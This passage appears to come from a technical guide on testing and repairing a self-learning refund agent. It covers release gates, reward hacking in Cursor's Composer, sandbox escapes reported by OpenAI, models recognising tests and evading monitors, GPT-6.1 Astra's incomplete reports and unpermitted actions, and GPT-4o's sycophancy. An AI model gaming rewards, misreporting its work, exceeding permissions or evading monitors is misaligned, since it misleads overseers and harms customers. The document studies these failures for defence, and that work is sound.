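| Related tasks | A valid refund after ten days, a parcel in the courier's new format | Results as good as before the repair |
| Later session | All of these again, after the agent has learned from new chats | No faster return of the habit than in the control |

Lin and colleagues' survey proposes setting the minimum score on the related tasks above what the agent can reach with its memory off, so an agent with an empty memory can't pass.

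In some of the runs, the shop should also place any leftover entries about refunds directly into the agent's context. Otherwise, a repaired agent may pass only because its search happens to miss a leftover entry, and a change to the search software could bring that entry back. The survey describes MemCut, a benchmark that separates what ordinary retrieval finds from what a reader can recover when given the surviving items.

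The later session checks for relearning. The agent and the control should both process the same new chats and go through several nightly summaries, because the original rule emerged only after a summary. If both start skipping checks, the repair worked but the star ratings are producing the habit again. If only the repaired agent starts skipping them, the repair probably missed something. An immediate test can't distinguish these two cases, and it would also have missed the recurrences that Wang and colleagues found after their repairs.

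### Who runs the test and when to stop

Whoever made the repair knows which entries they removed and will tend to write tests for those. AfterDeleteBench withholds the secret from the querying program and gives the answer to a separate evaluator. At the shop, a second employee could write the requests from company policy and old complaints, without seeing the list of deleted entries. Ordinary code can then count payments made without a completed eligibility check, which avoids the false alarms of a language-model judge.

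If the shop has to erase a customer's data, somebody must also inspect the logs, backups and caches. Behavioural tests can't show that stored text is gone, and the AUBench paper explicitly makes no such claim for its results. A pass applies only to the model, instructions and tools in the test, so the shop should repeat the tests when it changes any of them.

The shop should set the number of runs and the passing score before it starts. If the passing score allows no failures, it can stop the test at the first failure. It then has to look for the remaining cause, repair the agent again and start a new test with fresh requests.

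Repeating the test until the agent passes would defeat its purpose. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure, but a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. If a second repair also fails, restoring version 51 may cost the shop less than another search for what the repair missed.

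## Testing a reinforcement-learning update in a sandbox before redeployment

So far, every repair to the refund agent has changed stored text. If the shop instead uses its chats to train a model's weights, it has to catch any bad lesson before deploying the new weights, because it can't delete that lesson separately afterwards.

### How Cursor trains on live use

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers mostly do this with simulated tasks before release. Cursor also does it with people who are using Composer, the model behind its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop:

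1. Cursor serves a checkpoint to users, and the editor records how they respond to its work.
2. Software condenses billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and starts collecting again.

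One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The weights stay fixed between releases, so even at this pace Cursor can test each version and hold back a bad one.

The speed helps keep training *on-policy*, meaning that the data come from the same version of the model that the training is about to change. This makes training easier, while older data increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Live data are also noisy. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation can have the model try one task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. A real user sends a request once and sees one answer, so a low reward could mean a bad answer or a hard request. Cursor needs large batches to average this out.

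Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these gains are.

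A bad lesson can also produce these gains. An agent at the shop that had learned to skip the eligibility check would do well on all three measures, because its refunds would not be reversed, its customers would complain less and its replies would arrive sooner.

### Two reward hacks in Composer

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of *reward hacking* in training, where a model earns reward by a route its designers did not intend.

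Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to send broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. On a task the model completes 20% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. Discarded examples have no effect on training, so broken calls become more likely as real attempts become less likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not say how they noticed the problem.

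In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it was not penalised for code it did not write. This behaviour is harder to recognise in a single conversation, since some of those questions are useful. Because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and the rate of editing would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

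In both cases, the model found an outcome that carried no penalty. An operator can look for such outcomes before training by listing every way a task can end without a score. At the shop, these include unrated chats, chats that time out and chats that the agent hands to an employee.

### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any part of the product that feeds into the reward, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack serves as a bug report. They also argue that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model.

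Most of the argument depends on that "if", and Cursor's examples support it only modestly. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor's software was discarding those records. Cursor found the excessive clarifying questions by tracking the editing rate, and Jackson and colleagues do not mention complaints in either case.

The argument is weakest for faults that users like. The shop's customers will never report an improper refund as a bug, and OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users, scored well with them before its release. The argument also fails for faults that users can't see. If a coding agent writes a login page that works but has a security hole, the edit stays in the code and the training software counts it as a success. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of an edit, but a hole like this might not be discovered until a year later.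 Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks, where the user judges a finished result and the feedback is clearer. That should help with faults that show up in the result, but not with hidden ones.

Who gives the feedback can also bias it. Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, says in the Sequoia Capital podcast that people don't use a bad model and so give no feedback on it, which he offers as a reason to train a model well in simulation before any live training. This also suggests that live rewards come mainly from users who stayed, while those who left in frustration are missing from the data, much as the broken tool calls were.

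Cursor's argument holds for faults that users notice quickly and dislike, but even then a user has to experience the fault before anyone reports it. For other faults, the operator needs a measure that doesn't depend on user satisfaction, such as the shop's count of unchecked refunds.

### The release gate

A *release gate* is the set of tests a new checkpoint must pass before it serves users. Suppose the shop now runs its own open-weight model and trains it weekly on rated chats.

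Training should take place on machines separate from live systems. These machines work from copies of the chats and have no passwords for the payment system and no network route to it. The training produces a file of weights, which is not deployed until it passes the remaining tests.

The shop then tests the checkpoint on held-out tasks, which weren't used in training. It should also measure success in a way that wasn't used in training. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) shows why. The RLinf team reproduced the method that Cursor first used for Tab, its code-completion model, where the reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. The team didn't have enough real users, so it had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score the completions from 0 to 10. On 1,000 test examples, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 4.5 to 6.9, while a 32-billion-parameter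 model from the same series scored 6.5. The test code was new to the model, but DeepSeek-V3.1 apparently replaced users in training too, so some of the gain may reflect what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly. Likewise, a rise in simulated stars is weak evidence that the shop's new checkpoint is better.

The same stage should include harmful and ambiguous requests, as in the audit of new lessons. The result holds only for the checkpoint tested, because habits differed widely between random seeds in the distillation experiments.

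The tests should also run on the software that will serve customers. Dzhulgakov says the same weights can give slightly different probabilities in training and serving software, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. The differences are larger in models that send each token through only a few of their many parts, since a tiny change can select a different part. He says this usually matters little in ordinary use, but testing on the serving software takes almost no extra work.

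Next, the shop tests the new weights with the memories and playbooks they will meet in service. Composer 2 shows how closely weights and stored text can interact. According to Cassano, reinforcement learning trains the model both to write good summaries when its context fills up and to follow them closely. An update can therefore change what an agent writes into memory as well as how literally it follows what it reads there. The shop can check this with four combinations. These invented counts show unchecked refunds in 500 runs where the eligibility tool times out:

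| Weights | Empty memory | Copy of the live memory |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 6 |
| New | 6 | 31 |

The fault appears only when the shop runs the new weights with the live memory, perhaps because the new model follows the note "do not keep customers waiting" more literally. Testing the new weights with an empty memory, or the live memory with the current weights, shows no problem. The test should also cover a few nightly summaries, since the new model will write those too.

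After that, engineers can run the new version on copies of live traffic, which is called shadow testing. The current version answers the customer. The new version receives the same message, but its reply goes only to a log, its payments go to a simulated tool, and its notes go to a copy of the memory. This tests the new version on odd requests that no test writer would think of. However, the customer's next message responds to the current version's reply, so once the two versions have replied differently, the rest of the copied chat no longer fits the new one. Shadow testing is therefore most reliable for the first reply.

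The new version serves a small group of customers only after sandbox testing. RLinf suggests starting with users who opt in to new models and deploying the update if an A/B test shows a higher acceptance rate. Volunteers are probably more forgiving than most customers, so the comparison should assign customers to versions at random. If the agent has power over payments, the shop also needs to check more than the acceptance rate.

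The shop has to write down its stop conditions before the first of these tests, while nobody yet has a result to defend. One condition might stop the release at once after any payment above €500 without an eligibility check. Another might compare the two versions' failure rates after a fixed number of chats. The number has to be fixed because an operator who checks ten times during the test and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level will stop about 19% of the time even if the two versions are equally good. The shop should keep the previous version ready to take over.

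Careful testing takes time, which conflicts with the reason for Cursor's five-hour loop. If testing takes two days, the operator must either skip about nine of every ten updates or keep training on data from an older version. Cassano expects the interval between updates to lengthen as agents take on longer tasks, so the conflict may ease. The shop trains once a week, so it has time for two days of testing.

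### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the current version fails on 1% of requests and the shop wants to notice if the new one fails on 2%. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent runs each version needs is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level, the chance of reporting a difference between two equally good versions, at 5%. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real rise, at 80%, so the test would miss one such rise in five. For a rise from 1% to 2%, the formula gives about 2,300 runs per version.

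A small release is a poor way for the shop to collect these numbers. If it handles 1,000 chats a day and gives the new version 5% of them, it needs 46 days to reach 2,300, and by then a version that fails on 2% of requests will have failed about 46 customers. But Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf, so 1% of its traffic would supply 2,300 requests in under a minute. At that scale, choosing what to count is a much bigger problem than getting enough requests.

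The shop needs far fewer runs if it knows where the failures occur. Suppose they all occur when the eligibility tool times out, which it does in 5% of requests. A rise from 1% to 2% overall is then a rise from 20% to 40% among the timeouts, and a test made up only of timeouts needs about 80 runs per version. Sending the same requests to both versions can also help. At best, if the new version fails on every request the old one did and on another 1% of requests, about 800 requests are enough. In practice the saving is smaller, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

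Small changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.2% takes about 43,000 runs per version, and few operators will do that many for every release. Yet five releases that each add 0.2 points bring the failure rate to 2%. If the shop compares each release only with the one before, using 2,300 runs per version, each comparison has a 7% to 10% chance of detecting the increase. If each comparison uses fresh runs, the chance that at least one of the five detects an increase is about a third. Comparing the fifth release with the version from before the first raises the chance to 80%.

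The shop should therefore keep one old checkpoint as a fixed reference and test every release against both it and the previous version. It should run all three on the same current requests, or a change in what customers ask will look like a change in the model. It should replace the reference only after a full review, because later tests against the new reference won't show what the agent had already lost.

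Limits inside the training software don't remove this risk. RLinf uses PPO, a standard algorithm that restricts how far a single update can move the model. Its experiment left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and the team chose small steps to reduce the danger of forgetting. Small steps in the same direction can still add up.

Frequent releases cause false alarms as well. A company that releases every five hours makes about 33 comparisons a week. At the 5% level, it can expect one or two significant differences a week even if nothing has changed. Staff who see too many false alarms will probably start to ignore them. A stricter threshold produces fewer but needs more runs, so it may be better to test each release for large faults and the week's total change for small ones.

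### What a sandbox cannot guarantee

All these numbers apply to deployment only if the agent behaves in the sandbox as it would with customers. Cassano says Cursor's models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and then behave differently. He says they try tricks in the simulation to earn more reward, so a test might show more cheating than users would see.

For a release gate, the opposite error is more dangerous. If an agent fails on a share p of real requests, recognises a share s of the tests, and never fails when it recognises one, the measured failure rate is

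(1 − s) × p

An agent that fails on 2% of real requests, but recognises half the tests and behaves well on those, will appear to fail on 1%. A new version that has only become better at recognising tests will therefore look safer than the old one. This seems to be a current problem. According to OpenAI's documentation for a model released in November 2026, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

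The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI now wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress. This is sensible, but a threshold covers only detected recognition, and thezvi notes that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without showing it. Copied traffic makes a test harder to recognise because the requests are real, although a payment tool that behaves oddly may still reveal the test. The operator should also compare the failure rate in the sandbox with the rate in the small release. If the rate is clearly higher in the small release, the sandbox results can't support a wider release.

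A sandbox can also fail to contain the agent. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which models under test reached other organisations' systems online. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) draws on a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to conclude that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

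In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks in the summer and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It also expanded its monitoring of tool use, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. By November it held that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it was using teams of its strongest models to look for ways out of the sandbox.

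The shop's model is far less capable, but the shop can keep it off the internet too. This makes the test less realistic, because an agent that never gets a response from the courier's website is not doing its ordinary job and has one more clue that it is in a test. Using recorded responses from the real website is a reasonable compromise, as long as the recordings cover the agent's requests.

### Safety cases for training runs

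After a gate produces test results, someone still has to argue that together they justify a release. Other industries do this with a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea one stage earlier, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

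The technical part of the proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, developers would have people and AI agents check the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the tests, and keep the agents' records in storage that nobody can edit. They would also use checkpoints from the training run to attack their own sandboxes, which is a better test than using an older model.

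*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how OpenAI would approve a training run. After the training team writes its argument for the run, another person writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a problem that undermines the argument, such as a new security vulnerability, the company pauses every run that relies on it. After a serious incident, researchers would run controlled experiments to look for the cause, and the company would publish their findings.

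The dissenting report and the individual vetoes seem especially useful, because they give someone other than the training team the power to stop a run. But all the vetoes belong to senior managers at the company that wants the model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would extend them to the board and the technical staff. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. The shop could likewise count an unchecked refund as an incident, even if its payment tool rejects it.

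The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, so it doesn't suit live learning. In Cursor's loop, users supply the training data by using the deployed model, and an argument about training alone would leave out how that data is produced. A company also couldn't write and dispute a new argument every five hours. It would probably make one argument for the whole loop, with limits on how far the model may move from a fixed reference and a list of events that suspend automatic releases. OpenAI's November account does go beyond training. It describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

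### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published its proposal, it also said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

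The model had also improved in other ways. Jain said it was less prone to "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes her as saying that safety and alignment always involve a trade-off. This improvement may be connected to one of the faults, because training that rewards an agent for persisting could also reward it for exceeding its permission, much as the benign skills raised both accuracy and unsafe actions. This is a guess, since none of these reports describes the training or gives a failure rate.

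This is a fairly clear example of release tests that worked. They compared the new model with its predecessor, covered honesty and permission as well as capability, and stopped the release before any customer had used the model. OpenAI also didn't lose all its work, because it hoped to run new reinforcement learning on the same base model. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business. But the tests protected only the public. OpenAI had paused the training of other models that month after the agent reached the public chatbot, and that problem arose during training, before any release test could apply.

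Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, and that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, with their internet access cut off. According to the documentation that thezvi quotes, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, which is close to one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra shows that reporting had become less complete since the last public release, a decline that might have looked like progress if the new model had been compared with the shelved one.

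## Reversing a weight update after release

A faulty checkpoint can pass every pre-release test and reach users, and the operator then has to repair weights that are already deployed. In the best-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in April 2025 and withdrew it the same month.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic: it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting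 sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds the thumbs with weight w, the honest reply leads by

(0.8 − 0.6) + w(0.5 − 0.9) = 0.2 − 0.4w

With w at 0.3, the lead is 0.08, so training still favours honesty. If another change adds an equal pull towards flattery, the lead becomes −0.04 and training favours flattery, although either change alone would have looked safe. This fits OpenAI's early assessment that the changes had each seemed beneficial individually but may together have shifted the model towards flattery.

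The checks before release gave conflicting results. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later described this as the wrong decision.

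In a blog post, Willison (2025) compares OpenAI's account to the report engineers write after an outage. He thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its automated tests and A/B tests over its testers. The A/B tests were also poorly suited to finding this fault, because they measured the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had used as a reward signal in training.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version back before paying subscribers, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

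OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving short-term feedback too much weight and said the company planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, OpenAI committed to treating problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it can't measure them precisely and the A/B results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, add an optional trial phase for some releases, and announce even subtle updates. The entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* had described the April model as more proactive and better at guiding conversations, which gave users little warning.

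### OpenAI's practice since

In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Software was already counting these flags, so detecting the problem didn't depend on people's impressions of the model.

By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing a full safety report for an update to ChatGPT's everyday models. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) includes simulated long conversations that test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in the simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI released it anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate why the results differed. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable live result than to a warning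 from another source. But this time the live test measured the specific problem, and outsiders could read about the conflicting results on release day.

A correction can also make a model worse in other ways. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the one from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its score on a set of difficult health questions fell from 27.2 to 22.8 out of 100. Because the answers also became shorter, it is unclear whether the reduction in flattery contributed to these results.

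### Restoring, detaching and retraining

Restoring a checkpoint gives the operator exactly the old weights but, like any rollback, discards every later improvement. An operator might hope to subtract only the bad update. If Δₖ is the change that update k made to the weights θ, then after n updates

θₙ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

and anyone who saved the checkpoints can calculate θₙ − Δₖ. But training calculated each later change for a model that already contained Δₖ, so the result is a model that nobody has trained or tested. It is not the model that would have existed without the bad update.

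An adapter makes a clean subtraction possible under certain conditions. A common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Training changes only the adapter's matrices, A and B, so unloading the adapter restores the original weights, W, exactly. Unloading doesn't fix a fault that was already in W, and it can't restore W if the operator merged the adapter into W and continued training. The shop could train one adapter on refunds and another on deliveries, so that it can unload one without losing the lessons in the other, as long as neither builds on the other. Cursor can't reverse Composer's live training by unloading an adapter, because that training changes all the weights.

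The remaining approach is to keep the current weights and train them further. In corrective training, the shop could reward the agent for waiting for the eligibility check. Unlearning instead trains against examples of the unwanted material. In a simple version, gradient difference, training minimises

L_retain(θ) − L_forget(θ)

where L is the model's prediction error on the material to keep and the material to forget. This keeps later improvements, at least in principle. But a model can meet this objective by no longer producing the material, even if the information is still in its weights.

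### Whether unlearned behaviour returns

Most of the evidence suggests that unlearning tends to hide knowledge rather than remove it. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning research, concludes that this is true of methods that raise the model's error on the data to be forgotten, and that the hidden knowledge can reappear after harmless further training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes suppressed behaviour from weakened knowledge and true removal, and classes most gradient-based methods as suppression. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) proposes that some neurons learn to block the output of knowledge that the model still has. Later updates could presumably weaken this block, since training often makes models forget things they learned earlier.

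Researchers test an unlearned model by training it again and measuring what returns. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a suppressed secret came back after one to three steps of training on the secret itself. Before that training, a probe that reads the model's internal state could still detect the secret perfectly. The suppression survived training on background text that never mentioned the secret.

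However, later training on harmless data can bring back what a model has unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors and made it unlearn ten of those authors. They then tested which kind of harmless data would bring back the ten names. One set of questions was about the same ten authors but didn't ask for their names, for example where they were born. The other set asked for full names in the same wording as the forgotten questions, but about different authors.

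The questions with similar wording restored the forgotten names far more often under all three unlearning methods. In one case, they restored names within a few training steps, while the other set restored none even after many. An earlier benchmark had found that the topic mattered most, but its sets differed in size and so received different amounts of training. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every set for the same number of steps, most of the topic's advantage disappeared. Rewriting the material to be forgotten in varied forms before unlearning made it much less likely to return.

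This is a serious problem for a company that trains on live use. Refund chats at the shop follow much the same pattern, so ordinary weekly training could bring back a habit the shop had suppressed. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments mainly tested facts, and habits may behave differently.

Newer methods hold up better, but not completely:

- *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that most methods change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which further training easily restores. Targeting the minor components considerably reduced recovery.
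- In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025), most methods exceeded 45% accuracy on the forgotten material after one round of training on similar data. The proposed method stayed below 40% after five rounds.
- The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted better than standard ones but fell short of a model retrained without the material. That is the fair comparison, since any model can learn the material afresh.
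- In *Less is More* (2026), further training on a fifth of the forgotten data partly restored it. The most resistant method there suppressed the model's internal representations more aggressively, but it didn't prevent relearning either.
- *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 in a test that combined forgetting with general performance, against 0.83 for the next best method. It still suffered when researchers trained it on the forgotten material.

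Each of the five papers tests its own method, so these results are probably on the favourable side. An operator should treat an unlearned model much like one with an override and test it again after every later update.

### Repairing a skill stored in weights

*MEMOREPAIR* compares seven such methods with full retraining. The test used a 7-billion-parameter model with an adapter trained on tool-use records. A repair passed if it suppressed enough of the removed material and kept enough of the adapter's usefulness. Computing time is given relative to LUNE's, a method that trains a small adapter on negative examples.

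| Method | Removed material suppressed | Usefulness kept | Repairs that passed | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 91.8% | 96.2% | 92.5% | 8.4 |
| LUNE | 86.4% | 93.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| SBU | 86.9% | 92.8% | 83.6% | 1.8 |
| OOO | 87.4% | 92.5% | 83.2% | 1.4 |
| BLUR | 88.2% | 91.9% | 82.1% | 3.7 |
| SimNPO | 80.4% | 90.7% | 75.8% | 1.2 |
| NPO | 81.7% | 88.9% | 72.4% | 1.3 |
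| RMU | 78.9% | 91.1% | 71.6% | 1.5 |

LUNE looks like the best trade-off in *MEMOREPAIR*, because it passed almost as often as retraining in about an eighth of the computing time. But the comparison measures suppression immediately after the repair and doesn't include a relearning test, where retraining should have its main advantage. *MEMOREPAIR* also retrains only an adapter, so the difference in computing time is probably much larger for a whole model.

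### What a restored checkpoint leaves behind

A restored model reads whatever the faulty one wrote. If the shop's faulty checkpoint saved a note to "avoid holding customers up with checks", the restored one may follow it. If it does, customers give its quick refunds five stars, and the next training round puts the habit back into the weights. Conversations still open when the model is restored carry the same risk.

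OpenAI found that user memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. The April update had also changed when the model saves memories. OpenAI does not mention checking the memories that the faulty version saved before it was rolled back.

Another experiment in *MEMOREPAIR* shows why both stores need repair. The effect on tasks is again a calculated estimate.

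| Repair | Later actions that used invalid information | Removed material suppressed in the weights | Estimated effect on tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% | −7.42 |
| Weights only | 83.4% | 85.7% | −3.00 |
| Memory only | 0% | 12.5% | −5.22 |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% | −1.86 |

Repairing the weights left most of the invalid memory in use, and repairing the memory hardly changed the weights. Doing both repairs together took slightly less work than doing them separately because they share some steps.

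A faulty model may also have written training data for its successors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced this to a reward for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for replies with these words than for replies to the same task without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

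The habit also spread to replies without that personality. OpenAI describes a loop in which training rewards replies that contain the habit, and later training uses some of them as examples. It found many such replies in the training data for GPT-5.5. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to give Codex, its coding agent, an instruction not to mention goblins.

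Restoring an older version of GPT-5.4 would not have helped GPT-5.5. The filter was also unusually easy to write, because the fault was the use of particular words. A habit of skipping checks is not tied to particular words, and in the distillation experiments described earlier, new models learned a deletion habit from data that a word filter had cleaned.

### The order of repair

A faulty model in a product may have written memories and generated training data, and later updates may have been built on its weights. No published test covers the whole repair, but the way these parts affect each other suggests an order for fixing them.

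1. Pause live training and memory writes, and add an override for the harmful behaviour.
2. Restore the last checkpoint without the fault. Before it serves anyone, hide the memories and playbook entries written since the fault appeared, and end open sessions.
3. List what the faulty versions produced, including memories, training examples, and any other models or adapters trained from them. This is feasible only if the software labels each item with the model version that wrote it.
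4. Repair the memory, using the restored model to rewrite summaries and lessons. The faulty model could write the fault back in.
5. Correct the reward and clean the training data.
6. Retrain the later improvements from the restored checkpoint. Doing this before step 5 would teach the fault again.
7. Test the new weights together with the repaired memory, then allow memory writes, and resume live training last.

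### A fault from four checkpoints ago

Suppose the shop trains its model once a week and now runs checkpoint 12. Tests of the saved versions show that checkpoint 7 waits for the eligibility check and checkpoint 8 often doesn't. The fault therefore entered with update 8, and restoring checkpoint 7 discards five updates, 8 to 12. Each update takes six hours of training, corrective training takes four, and final testing takes two days. These figures are invented.

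| Version | Unchecked refunds in 300 timeout tests | Ordinary requests completed | Hours until ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 12, unrepaired | 210 | 86% | 0 |
| Checkpoint 7, restored | 3 | 80% | 1 |
| Checkpoint 7, then five updates redone | 3 | 85% | 78 |
| Checkpoint 12 with corrective training | 4 | 86% | 52 |
| The same, after two more weekly updates in a sandbox | 48 | 87% | 64 |

The shop should restore checkpoint 7 at once, whichever repair it chooses, because stopping the improper refunds matters more than the extra requests the older version will leave unfinished. At 1,000 chats a day, there will be about 60 of these a day, or roughly 200 by the time the retrained version is ready.

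Corrective training looks slightly better until the shop trains the model further on ordinary chats and the habit starts to return. To rule out a fault in the new chats or the reward, the shop should put the retrained version through the same two updates. If that version still fails only about three times, the corrective training had suppressed the habit without removing it. This check adds 12 hours, so corrective training is only 14 hours faster than retraining.

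Retraining is not an exact repair either. Each checkpoint depends on the previous one and on the chats Dₖ that the previous one produced:

θₖ₊₁ = U(θₖ, Dₖ)

Here U is the training procedure. Checkpoint 7 produced the chats used for update 8, so the shop can reuse them with a corrected reward. But faulty versions produced the chats used for updates 9 to 12. The shop can drop the refund chats from these and use the rest, although the rest come from a different version of the model and might still show the habit. Or it can collect new chats with each retrained version, which takes four more weeks.

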